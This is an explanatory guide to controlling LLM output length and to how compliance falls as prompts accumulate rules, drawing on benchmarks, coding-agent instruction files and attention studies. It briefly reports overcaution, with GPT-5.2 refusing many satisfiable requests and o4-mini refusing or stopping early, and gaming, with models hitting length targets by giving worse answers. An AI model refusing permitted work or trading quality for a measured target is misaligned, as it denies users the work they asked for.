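A high maximum can lengthen an answer. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 422 words on average with no limit and 881 with a limit of 1,000. All eight models tested wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much with the 1,000-word limit as without it. They seem to have treated the maximum partly as a target, which keeps answers close to the limit when it is short. Claude averaged 49 words with a limit of 50 and 94 with a limit of 100.

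Allowing a range is a simple way to raise compliance. When Zhan and colleagues asked models for an exact number of words, the models missed it about half the time, but their average error was only 0.71 words. When allowed 8 to 12 words instead, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time. Wording also mattered less than it did for exact counts, though an "avoid" version of the instruction still lowered compliance by 8.8 points. Asking for "exactly 50 words" when 47 would be acceptable makes the task harder for no benefit.

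### Putting the count into the text

If a model can't keep a count internally, it can write one down. Xie and Lee added instructions to the prompt that make the model write a numbered marker before every word, counting down to zero. A six-word answer looks like this:

```
<6>Refunds <5>may <4>cost <3>us <2>£40,000 <1>today. <0>
```

The model only has to subtract one from the previous marker to write the next. The markers also show how many words are left, which helps the model plan the ending. A program removes the markers before anyone reads the text.

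When asked to summarize news articles in exactly 50 words, GPT-4.1 hit the count 18.1% of the time with an ordinary instruction and 85.8% of the time with the countdown. Its average error fell from 1.78 words to 0.46.

With the countdown, some models hit the target length more often, but their average error grew. Qwen3 8B's share of summaries with exactly the right length rose from 5.0% to 90.8%, while its average error rose from about 7 words to 111. The summaries that missed must have been off by about 1,200 words on average, so a program that uses the countdown still has to check the length. In other tests, o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers.

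Writing this way can also harm the content. On a more varied set of tasks, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's exact matches from 9.7% to 74.9% but lowered its average quality rating from 4.84 to 4.06. The compliance rate of over 95% given for these tasks in the paper's abstract is inconsistent with its results table. When the model wrote a free draft first and then rewrote it with the countdown in the same response, it achieved 66.9% exact matches and a rating of 5.33. A marker takes perhaps three tokens, so the countdown alone may triple or quadruple the number of tokens needed for a short answer.

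The countdown is also less precise on long texts. When Zhang and colleagues set targets of up to 8,192 words, it cut GPT-4.1's average deviation from 22% to 6%, but only 39% of answers were exactly the right length.

*Plan-and-Write* prompts the model to list its words one by one with a number beside each, then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. A program keeps only the paragraph, so the numbers don't appear in the final text. Akinfaderin and colleagues compared two versions of this method with two ordinary instructions, using targets from 20 to 5,000 words.

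The new prompts did better for four of six models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved most, with its average deviation falling by 37.6% to 8.8%. The reader gets text without markers, but the model has to write everything at least twice and can add or lose a word while copying, as in a 100-word example that came out at 99. All the summaries were of one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, and the models are now old.

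Current reasoning models can draft and count like this without special instructions, so these prompts are probably most useful for models that don't reason first, or that have reasoning switched off to save time.

### Having a program do the counting

Xiao and colleagues gave models a running count of their output, like the one people usually get from a text editor when they write to a word limit. Their software pauses generation at the end of each sentence, counts what the model has written, inserts a short note with the total and lets the model continue. The prompt explains the notes.

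For summaries of government reports, the results for Qwen3 8B were:

| Unit | Average error without notes | Average error with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 52.0 | 22.8 |
| Words | 60.6 | 21.2 |
| Sentences | 3.8 | 0.6 |

The share of summaries within 10 words of the target rose from 6% to 48%. Quality ratings for the word-limited summaries barely changed, from 4.95 to 4.93. An earlier method, Markergen, inserted counts inside sentences and worked in several stages. The researchers' reconstruction of it used about five times as many tokens and produced worse text. Feedback did not always help. Qwen3 4B's error in tokens rose slightly, from 58 to 61.

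On general questions, models with feedback sometimes reached the target length by giving worse answers, and the researchers had to train them further to fix this. The method also needs software that can interrupt the model mid-answer, which developers using a hosted service may not have.

Any developer can count the words after the model finishes and ask for a revision, as in DSPy's retries with feedback. Keeping the earlier attempts in the conversation seems to help. When Xie and Lee had GPT-4.1 try repeatedly for an exact count, a version that kept the whole conversation succeeded 67.4% of the time with about eight extra calls, compared with 32.0% and nearly twelve calls for a version that didn't. The version that kept the conversation also received a higher quality rating (5.78) than either countdown method.

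A looser length limit takes fewer than the eight calls needed for an exact count, as *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) indicates. Three small commercial models, including GPT-5 mini, wrote reading passages of a set length and difficulty. With a mechanism that retried when the length was off, they needed about two attempts on average and finished within 7 to 12% of the target length. But only 21 to 32% of the passages had the right difficulty, which the mechanism didn't check.

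An agent with a tool for executing code can run the count itself. OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends giving GPT-5.5 tools to check its output wherever validation is possible.

### Verbosity settings and token caps

Some providers offer a length setting separate from the prompt. OpenAI's `text.verbosity` defaults to `medium`, and `low` gives shorter answers. The setting has no unit, so it can't express "at most 50 words". Its effect also varies by model, with `low` producing shorter answers on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4. OpenAI advises developers to state a word budget as well when they need one.

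Another OpenAI guide, *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025), suggests three to six sentences or at most five bullets for a typical answer, and at most two sentences for a yes-or-no question that needs a short explanation. Such limits are easy to count and keep answers in a readable shape, but they don't limit the word count, because two sentences can run to 80 words.

A token cap is the maximum number of tokens the software lets the model generate. It is the only one of these measures that never fails, because it cuts the text off. The cap does not make the model finish sooner unless the prompt also states a limit.

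*MA-Bench* shows how much content a cut can remove, although it cut finished briefs at 3,000 words instead of stopping the model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded only what remained. Gemini 3.8 Flash's briefs averaged 5,239 words, so the cut removed 43% of its text. If the briefs followed the order of topics in the prompt, the lost part would have included the analysis of forces and the proposed objectives. Gemini scored 0.371, while Qwen3.8-Max, which averaged 2,416 words and always finished, scored 0.410.

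A cap of 67 tokens would be a mistake for the manager's summary. If the 50-word summary needed 75 tokens, the cap would cut off its last few words even though it met the word limit. A cap can also stop a structured answer before its closing bracket, or a reasoning model before it starts its answer. A developer should set the cap well above the expected length, to stop runaway output such as Qwen3 8B's 1,200-word misses.

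### The 50-word summary, three ways

Suppose the manager only writes "at most 50 words". Low explicit limits like this worked on GPT-5, and many models will come close, but if the average length is near the limit, some answers will exceed it. Suppose the summaries average 49 words with a standard deviation of 2, an invented but plausible figure. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 23% will have more than 50 words. If the manager asks for at most 45 instead, and the average falls to 44, fewer than one in a thousand will exceed 50 words, but the average summary will lose five words of content.

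With **a countdown**, the prompt specifies markers from 50 down to 1, and a program strips them out. The result will often have exactly 50 words, which the manager doesn't need. If a 43-word summary would have been enough, the model has to add seven more words. Letting the model stop before reaching 1 would suit a maximum better, but Xie and Lee's rules forbid it. The markers also add about 150 tokens to an answer of about 67.

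A program can count the words in a draft and request a revision if there are too many. Suppose the model writes a 62-word summary. The program replies: "This summary has 62 words. Cut it to 50 or fewer, and keep the refunds and the rating." The model returns 47 words, and the program accepts them. The second call has to include the incident report again, perhaps 1,300 tokens of input, so that the model can check facts while it cuts. If 23% of first drafts are too long, this adds only about one call for every four requests. After a revision, the program should repeat its other checks.

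For this request, the best choice is to ask for 45 words and use the revision step as a backstop. Other kinds of limit call for other combinations:

| Kind of limit | What to put in the prompt or settings | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A general preference for short answers | A verbosity setting or a number of sentences | Read a sample now and then |
| A short maximum | An explicit number slightly below the real limit | Count, and ask for a cut if needed |
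| A long maximum | A word budget for each section | Count each section and shorten the longest |
| A range | Both ends of the range | Count, and report which end the answer missed |
| An exact count | A draft followed by a countdown, or a reasoning model | Count, and allow for several revisions |
| A long minimum | An outline, with the sections written in separate calls | Count, and ask for missing material |
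| A ceiling on cost | A token cap well above the expected length | Detect cut-off answers and discard or repair them |

The suggestions for long texts are inferences from how models fail, and the experiments described here didn't test them. These suggestions avoid asking a model to manage thousands of words at once, which even the best models in LIFEBench did badly. The benchmark's hardest test asked for at least 32,768 words, or as many as the model's output limit allowed. Only seven of the 26 models consistently met that minimum, even in the longest tenth of their answers.

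A minimum length needs a check beyond a word count, because a model can always reach 300 words by repeating itself. A request for a revision should therefore name what is missing, such as the cause of the outage, instead of asking for 40 more words.

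## How compliance falls as instructions accumulate

Prompts tend to grow. Suppose the finance director complains about an unexplained abbreviation in one summary and an American date in another. The manager adds a line to the prompt each time, and after a year it contains twenty requirements. If the model meets each of them 95% of the time, and failing one makes it no more likely to fail another, the chance that a summary meets all twenty is

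0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Almost two in three summaries therefore break at least one rule, even though checking each rule separately shows 95% compliance. For 95% of summaries to follow every rule, the model would have to follow each rule 99.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that adding a twentieth rule doesn't change how often a model follows the other nineteen. In most experiments, though, models follow each rule less often as the number of rules grows.

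### Up to twelve constraints

Vasileva's benchmark measures both effects. She gave 15 models more than 4,000 requests for short texts, each with one to twelve constraints from a pool of 36 types. A request with four constraints might be for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter e, has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software screened out combinations that no text could satisfy, and short programs checked every answer.

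With k constraints, the average per-instruction rate closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each extra constraint thus cut the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to requests with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 points on average. The all-pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and below 2% with eleven. With eight constraints, the models still met 40.7% of the individual constraints.

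The best model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint less than half the time once a request had seven of them. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

Many of these constraints are harder than anything in the manager's prompt. One type requires a sentence that correctly states its own word count, and models succeeded only 22% of the time even when it was the only constraint. Vasileva calls the upper end of her range a stress test and says real systems involve two to six high-level constraints, plus unstated norms.

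The limit on output length also lowered some scores, because reasoning models sometimes used up their tokens before they finished the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's all-pass rate stayed above half until five constraints, compared with three in the main test.

### Why multiplying the average goes wrong

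If every model met every constraint 40.7% of the time, and failures were independent, all eight constraints would be met together about 0.08% of the time (0.407^8). The measured rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher, and much of the gap arises because 40.7% is an average over models and constraints with different pass rates.

Imagine two models, one that meets each constraint 80% of the time and one that never meets any. Their average per-instruction rate is 40%, and 0.4^8 is only 0.07%. But the first model gets all eight right in 0.8^8, or 17%, of its answers, so the two together have an all-pass rate of 8.4%. In symbols, for two models with rates p and q,

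(p^k + q^k) / 2 ≥ ((p + q) / 2)^k

and the two sides are equal only if p = q or k = 1. Vasileva's models differed a great deal, with overall per-instruction rates between 15.5% and 79.8%. A few strong models must account for much of the 5.7%. If GPT-5.5 passed 40% of the requests with eight constraints, it would contribute 2.7 points of the average by itself. The same effect applies to constraints, because a request that happens to combine eight easy ones has a far better chance than the average suggests.

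Within a single model, failures were closer to independent. Vasileva measured how strongly failures on two constraints were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two always fail together. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. The highest values came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also breaks an acrostic spelled by the first letters of its sentences.

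However, she took the median across models for each pair, which hides models that tend to fail all the constraints at once. About half of GPT-5.2's failures on satisfiable requests were refusals, and a refusal breaks most constraints together. Multiplying published averages can give an estimate that is far off, so a developer who wants to know how often answers are fully correct should count the fully correct answers for the chosen model and prompt.

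### Which constraints suffer and what helps

Constraints on structure and order lost compliance twice as fast as constraints on words and letters. Some examples, averaged over the 15 models:

| Constraint | As the only constraint | Across requests of all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
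| Spell a word with the first letters of sentences | 99% | 50% |

The model can include or leave out a word without keeping a running count, but the other two constraints require it to keep track of the whole text, as a word limit does. Vasileva found that compliance dropped fastest on constraints that models often nearly met. She interprets a near miss as a sign that the model understood the constraint but couldn't keep following it. Part of the explanation may simply be that a constraint on every sentence gives the model more chances to break it.

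She also tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking for a plan before the answer made no consistent difference compared with a control with the same token limit. Having the model check and revise its answer raised the all-pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Generating five answers and accepting any that passed raised it by 22 to 24 points at best. The gain would have been 51 to 54 points if the attempts had been independent, so a model that failed a request once was likely to fail it again.

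Vasileva concludes that only better compliance with individual constraints can prevent the collapse, since retries and revision delay it by just one or two constraints. But a 22-point gain is worthwhile for a company that already runs a validator and can afford five calls.

### From ten rules to 160

Company prompts can contain far more than twelve rules. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Netanel Eliav asked five models for a short essay that obeyed 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules at once. Every prompt included five rules: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

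| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

At 80 rules, that amounts to about four perfect essays out of 800. At 120 and 160 rules there were none.

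The extra rules must have made the model worse at rules it could follow before, not just given it more chances to fail. If all rules were equally hard and independent, Claude Sonnet 5's result at ten rules would imply that it obeyed each one 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 60% of its essays with 80 rules would have been perfect, but none of the 160 were. Eliav also looked at the five permanent rules separately and found the same collapse by 80 rules. Attention may not be the only cause, since a long list of required words can also make it harder to stay within the word-count range.

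Eliav suggests redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules across several calls or adding a validation step. The experiment didn't test whether splitting the rules helps.

### Whether layout makes a difference

Eliav wrote each list of rules in four formats: Markdown with headings and bullets, plain text, flowing prose and a table. Markdown had no general advantage over plain text, although advice on prompting often favours it. For most models, the per-instruction rates for the two formats differed by a point or two, and the better format varied with the number of rules. Qwen 35B did better with plain text at five of the six list lengths, by 4.8 points at 160 rules.

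Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse with particular formats. With 40 rules, its per-instruction compliance rate was 18.1 points lower for prose than for plain text. Its visible answer often contained no essay, only what looked like the end of its private check of the rules. The other four models did not have this problem.

For most models, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message affected compliance more than the format did. With 160 rules, the move raised Claude Haiku 4.5's per-instruction compliance rate by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. A developer can easily test both placements, though neither produced a perfect essay with that many rules.

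Earlier research found much larger effects of format. According to *Prompt Design at Scale*, Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that changes in spacing, separators and capital letters moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. A study by He and colleagues that year compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best in every case, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to the choice. Those experiments measured success at a task, whereas Eliav's measured how often models followed rules, so the smaller effects don't prove that models have become less sensitive to format.

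Format can still affect how well current models find facts in long material. In a second experiment, Eliav filled the prompt with descriptions of fictional places, guilds and creatures, then asked about details. With about 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% of questions correctly from plain text and 82 to 87% from the other three formats. With about 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, at 86.7%, and worst with Markdown and prose, at 66.7%. A team that changes models should therefore test the layout again.

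### How many instructions a model can hold

IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, asks models to write a business report while following up to 500 instructions, each requiring the report to include a given word. Kutomanov (2026) summarises the results for 20 models in *Instruction Capacity*. At 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%, leaving out about 160 of the required words.

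Compliance fell in three patterns as the number of instructions grew. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, were nearly perfect up to a certain number and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their compliance early. A test with ten or twenty rules could therefore miss a sharp drop at a higher number. When there were many instructions, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke rules in the last third of the list noticeably more often than those in the first third, but this difference largely disappeared in shorter and much longer lists.

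Kutomanov objects that in most such tests, adding instructions also changes the task and makes it harder. To isolate the effect of the number of instructions, he used the simplest instruction he could find, which was to replace one word with another throughout a meaningless text. The rules are equally hard and designed not to interfere with each other, and a program can determine the correct word at every position. He defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules at which it still makes a given share of replacements correctly.

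GPT-4o mini could follow an estimated 37 to 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, based on a sample of 642,430 replacements. That capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules when every word in the text needed replacing. The difficulty therefore depends on both the number of rules and how often they apply. A 95% success rate is a lenient standard for a whole answer, because if 37 rules each applied once and errors were independent, only 15% of texts would be perfect.

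He hopes to use such measurements to express the load of any prompt in standard units, but he has tested only one old model. Replacing words is also a very different task from judging what would interest a finance director, and a model's capacity for the first may not predict its capacity for the second.

Results vary widely on tests with more natural requirements. In AdvancedIF, a 2025 benchmark that Kutomanov also describes, experts wrote realistic conversations with up to 20 criteria each, and GPT-5 met all the criteria in 77.9% of conversations. In AgentIF, which uses instructions from real agent applications, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. AdvancedIF uses a model as judge, which may inflate its scores. When Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once, a model judge put the success rate at 65.7%, while a program put it at 21.3%.

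### Standing instruction files

Developers who use coding agents keep many of their instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and many other agents use AGENTS.md. The file might include instructions to run the tests after each edit, or never to change a database table without updating the documentation.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the layout of these files affects compliance. He ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the file told the agent to start every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. No session without the file ever produced this comment, so its presence showed that the agent was following the rule. In the main experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, he varied four features of the files:

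| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five positions from top to bottom | 61.8–67.7% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A further analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one for length and nineteen to one for contradiction. For position and number of files, the data only rule out effects larger than about six points.

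McMillan's result need not conflict with the experiments on accumulating rules. He scored a single rule and padded the file with typical project notes, whereas in the other experiments every rule applied to the same short text. His result suggests that up to 500 lines of ordinary notes have little effect on compliance with one simple rule, but it doesn't show that an agent can follow 500 lines of rules. An agent that followed each rule about 64% of the time would follow three independent rules together only about 26% of the time.

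McMillan found the largest effect within sessions, where each further function the agent wrote lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. If the first function had an 80% chance of getting the comment, the eleventh would have about 69%. He noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, and it varied by task. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% for the latest ones, but there was no overall decline when it added a login system.

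Even with a single standing rule, the chance of full compliance falls with each additional function, because the agent has to follow the rule again. Of the 1,150 sessions in the main experiment, 394 had no omission. McMillan's figures imply that at least 378 of those came from two small tasks that usually needed only one function, so at most 16 of the 690 longer sessions followed the rule throughout. He recommends reminders during the session and automatic checks afterwards. A check for this rule would take a few lines of code.

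### What each extra rule costs

Instruction files usually grow because people and software keep adding to them. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, cite a survey of 1,867 code repositories in which these files more than doubled in length over their lifetimes and deletions became rarer.

They model the net value of a file roughly as

Σ (chance that rule i is relevant × benefit of following it × chance that the agent follows it) − cost of all the tokens

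The agent processes each rule's tokens in every session, whether or not the rule applies. Liu and colleagues also assume that adding a rule never makes the agent more likely to follow the others. If the agent follows only a limited number of rules per session, however many it receives, the total benefit has a ceiling, but each added rule still gives the agent more tokens to process. The researchers prove that the best file then has a maximum size, regardless of how many useful-looking rules are available. Adding every rule that would be worthwhile by itself can make the file arbitrarily worse than the best selection.

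The conclusion depends on that upper limit, and McMillan's experiment showed no sign of it at ordinary file lengths. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant rules from real files did reduce compliance.

Liu and colleagues prove that deleting the rules an agent ignores can remove valuable ones. For example, an agent might often forget to check for a regulator but always remember to use British spelling. The company can't tell from records of compliance which of these rules matters more.

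### The advice to shorten prompts

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both advised developers to shorten their prompts for new models. Anthropic cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. It had found that the system prompt, other instruction files and the user's request often conflicted. It also stopped repeating instructions in both the system prompt and tool descriptions, because the newer models no longer needed the repetition.

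OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests and cut token use by 41 to 66%. OpenAI describes the figures as directional and expects results to vary. The changes included removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

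Both companies ran these tests on their own models and coding tasks. The tests measure whether the code works, and might not detect that a model had stopped obeying a deleted rule. The manager's summary prompt could lose 80% of its text and still produce fluent summaries, but some would name customers. Still, the results show that a prompt written for an older model may contain a lot of text that no longer improves the work.

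The labs still recommend keeping some instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises describing the desired outcome instead of each step, and keeping words such as "always" and "never" for requirements that have no exceptions. "Name no customer" is such a requirement, but "always read the timeline first" probably has exceptions. OpenAI suggests that ordinary users include one or two hard rules, such as leaving approved budget figures unchanged, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*.

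Moving to a newer model is another reason to remove old instructions. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra follows longer instructions better than its predecessors but is also more sensitive to the contents of files such as AGENTS.md. An outdated rule that an older model overlooked may now stop the work, so OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to reconsider "be concise", because the new model is already more concise by default. The guide also offers several substantial blocks of instructions for behaviours that developers may want to change, including a list of four coding rules.

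OpenAI's method for shortening a prompt is to start with one that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same tests after each cut. The manager could do this with fifty old incident reports. The tests would have to check each rule that might be cut, including those that rarely apply. If only two of the fifty reports involve a regulator, removing the rule about regulators will barely change the score.

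### Loading instructions only when needed

If a rule applies only sometimes, a developer can keep it out of the prompt until it is relevant instead of deleting it. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure. For example, Claude Code's instructions for reviewing code have moved from the system prompt to a skill, a separate set of instructions that the agent can load when it needs them.

The agent starts with a short main file and brief descriptions of the other instructions available. When a task seems to match a description, the agent opens the full instructions, which are added to the prompt before it continues. Similarly, Claude Code searches for the full definitions of some tools before using them. It also loads some rules by location, reading a CLAUDE.md file inside a folder only when it works on that folder.

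The second step is the weak point, because if the agent doesn't recognise that a skill applies, it never loads the rules. Rules for rare cases are the easiest to miss. If a program can recognise the case, having the program add the rule is safer. The manager could use a few lines of code to search each incident report for the names of regulators and add the regulator rule to the prompt when one appears. Rules that apply to every request, such as the ban on customer names, should stay in the main prompt.

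Loading rules only when they apply reduces token costs and may help the model follow the remaining rules, but it doesn't reduce the number of rules that can fail. A rule about regulators can't fail on a report that involves none, so leaving it out of that prompt removes no possible failure. To reduce the number of possible failures, the developer has to take some rules away from the model. Code can convert dates, expand known abbreviations and restrict the severity rating to four values. If code reliably handled twelve of the manager's twenty requirements, the model would have eight left. At 95% each, it would meet all eight 66% of the time (0.95^8), compared with 36% for all twenty (0.95^20).

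## Why a single instruction gets outweighed

Moving rules into code leaves the model fewer to follow, but a model can break even one clear rule. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the required comment out of about a third of the functions it wrote, although the rule was a single plain sentence. A model's next word depends not only on the instruction but also on the incident report, the earlier conversation and the associations it learned in training, which together can outweigh a rule.

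### Attention and competing rules

To produce a token, a model combines information from the tokens before it. Attention is the step that sets how much each earlier token contributes. The model gives every earlier token a relevance score s, then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / Σ_i e^(s_i)

The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Many parallel units, called attention heads, make this calculation in each of the model's layers. Feed-forward networks between the attention steps process the result and add learned associations, such as the one between France and Paris.

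*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes instruction following as a competition between rules. In the paper's simplified model, the manager's instruction would supply a rule such as "if the next words would name a customer, write something else". The incident report would supply others, such as "if the sentence is about who lost payments, write Northgate Ltd". Rules that apply at the same time share the language model's attention, and the instruction fails when the other rules contribute more than its own.

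This suggests adding a constant B to the scores of the instruction's tokens, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by e^B. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply, the instruction's share of attention is

m·e^B / (m·e^B + k)

An instruction rule with nine competitors has a 10% share without a boost. If the boost factor e^B is 9, its share rises to 50%, and the competing text has to be 1.8 times as strong to override the instruction as it would without the boost.

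Guardieiro and colleagues applied the boost to every head and layer of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Compliance rose from 69% to 88% on instructions to write with a given emotion, and from 86% to 93% on instructions about adopting an AI persona. It stayed at 62.5% on factual questions and fell slightly, from 64% to 62%, on a toxicity task. Developers using a hosted service can't apply the method because they don't have access to the model's attention scores.

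This intervention shows that attention can affect compliance in that model, but not that too little attention caused the original failures. *Who is In Charge?* describes adding a vector to a model's internal state to strengthen the system prompt's authority. The vector strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, and even random vectors raised compliance. In Guardieiro and colleagues' comparison, a random vector raised success on the toxicity task from 5% for the unmodified model to 31%. An intervention can therefore raise compliance without revealing much about why the model failed before.

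### What the model would have written anyway

A ban is hardest to follow when the forbidden word is the obvious answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,500 prompts that each call for a single word, such as "Spill the ___". Rana first measured the probability that the model would give the expected word, here "beans", without a ban, then added an instruction not to use that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

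| Probability of the word without a ban | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 44% |

In the last group, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on prompts where it worked, but by only 0.19 where it failed. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the model's most likely answer contains the word. But the definitions don't explain why the same ban has such different effects on two prompts with equally obvious answers.

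Sometimes the ban makes the word more likely. To forbid "beans", the prompt has to contain "beans", and a word that has just appeared often becomes more likely to appear again, an effect called priming. Among the prompts where the word was unlikely to begin with, 62 failed, and on those the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Priming accounts for a minority of failures overall, since the ban raised the probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not far enough, and in the remaining 33% it changed little.

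Rana found that the forbidden word, such as "beans", got more attention than "do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain why the model fails. The first version of the paper had not checked the successes, so the pattern could be mistaken for an explanation. Failures differed from successes in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward networks pushed harder towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it less.

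Rana also intervened in those layers. While the model processed the prompt with the ban, Rana replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the run without the ban. Where the ban had worked, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38. Where the ban had failed, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which means that the ban had shifted the model's state toward the forbidden word. Replacing only a layer's attention output had much smaller effects. This causal evidence comes from one model, and it suggests that a ban doesn't act through attention alone.

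*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested for priming in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers followed "do not mention X" with filler text of different kinds and lengths and tracked the probability of X. They report that X became more likely right after the ban, most of all when the filler was related to the topic. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, showed almost no effect. Their main measure uses the probability after the longest filler as its baseline, so it may partly reflect how recently the prompt mentioned X, with or without a ban. Several of the models also had no instruction tuning. Rana's comparison of the same prompt with and without the ban is better evidence.

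Rana's failure rates are high compared with Vasileva's finding that models left out a given word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, but an essay can usually do without a particular word, while "Spill the ___" has one natural answer. The manager's request is probably between these two cases. A summary can say "a customer lost payments for three hours", but if the report names Northgate Ltd in every paragraph, that name is the easiest subject for the first sentence.

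The instruction "Name no customer" has the advantage of not containing a customer's name. A manager who saw Northgate Ltd in a summary might add "do not mention Northgate Ltd" or paste in the whole customer list. That would make the rule clearer, but it would also put the forbidden names into the instructions. It is safer to keep the list in the program that checks the summary.

### Patterns in the conversation

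Suppose the manager asks for summaries of several reports in the same chat, and the first three summaries name customers. If the fourth request says not to use names, the chat already contains three examples that do the opposite. Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested this kind of conflict on 13 models in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. A user told the model to answer every question in a certain way, for instance with "USA". The researchers then inserted between 1 and 50 replies in which the assistant had answered "EU" instead, asked a new question and recorded which answer the model gave.

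They also used instructions that called for varied answers, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The table gives the share of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths, and the number of contrary replies at which that share first fell to half or less.

| Model | Fixed answers | Switch point | Varied answers | Switch point |
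|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |

General ability didn't predict the results for fixed answers. Llama 3.3, an older model, almost never switched, and Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found similar variation between models with a different test. About a third of their 17 models preferred to copy a nearby example that conflicted with the rule in the prompt, and most of the others preferred the answer that fitted the rule.

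Longer conversations also put more text between the instruction and the answer, so distance might explain some of the decline. A follow-up experiment suggests that repetition matters more. When GPT-5.2 had to write a few sentences of random facts about one topic after many replies about another, it followed the instruction 79 to 94% of the time. When it had to sort each question into "science" or "humanities" after replies that all read "economics", it followed the instruction 17% of the time. The conversations had the same numbers of turns, but an identical one-word reply is much easier to copy than a paragraph. Gemma 3 27B showed the same difference, while Llama 3.3 did worse with varied text. Because summaries are varied text, three bad ones may do less harm than the fixed-answer results suggest.

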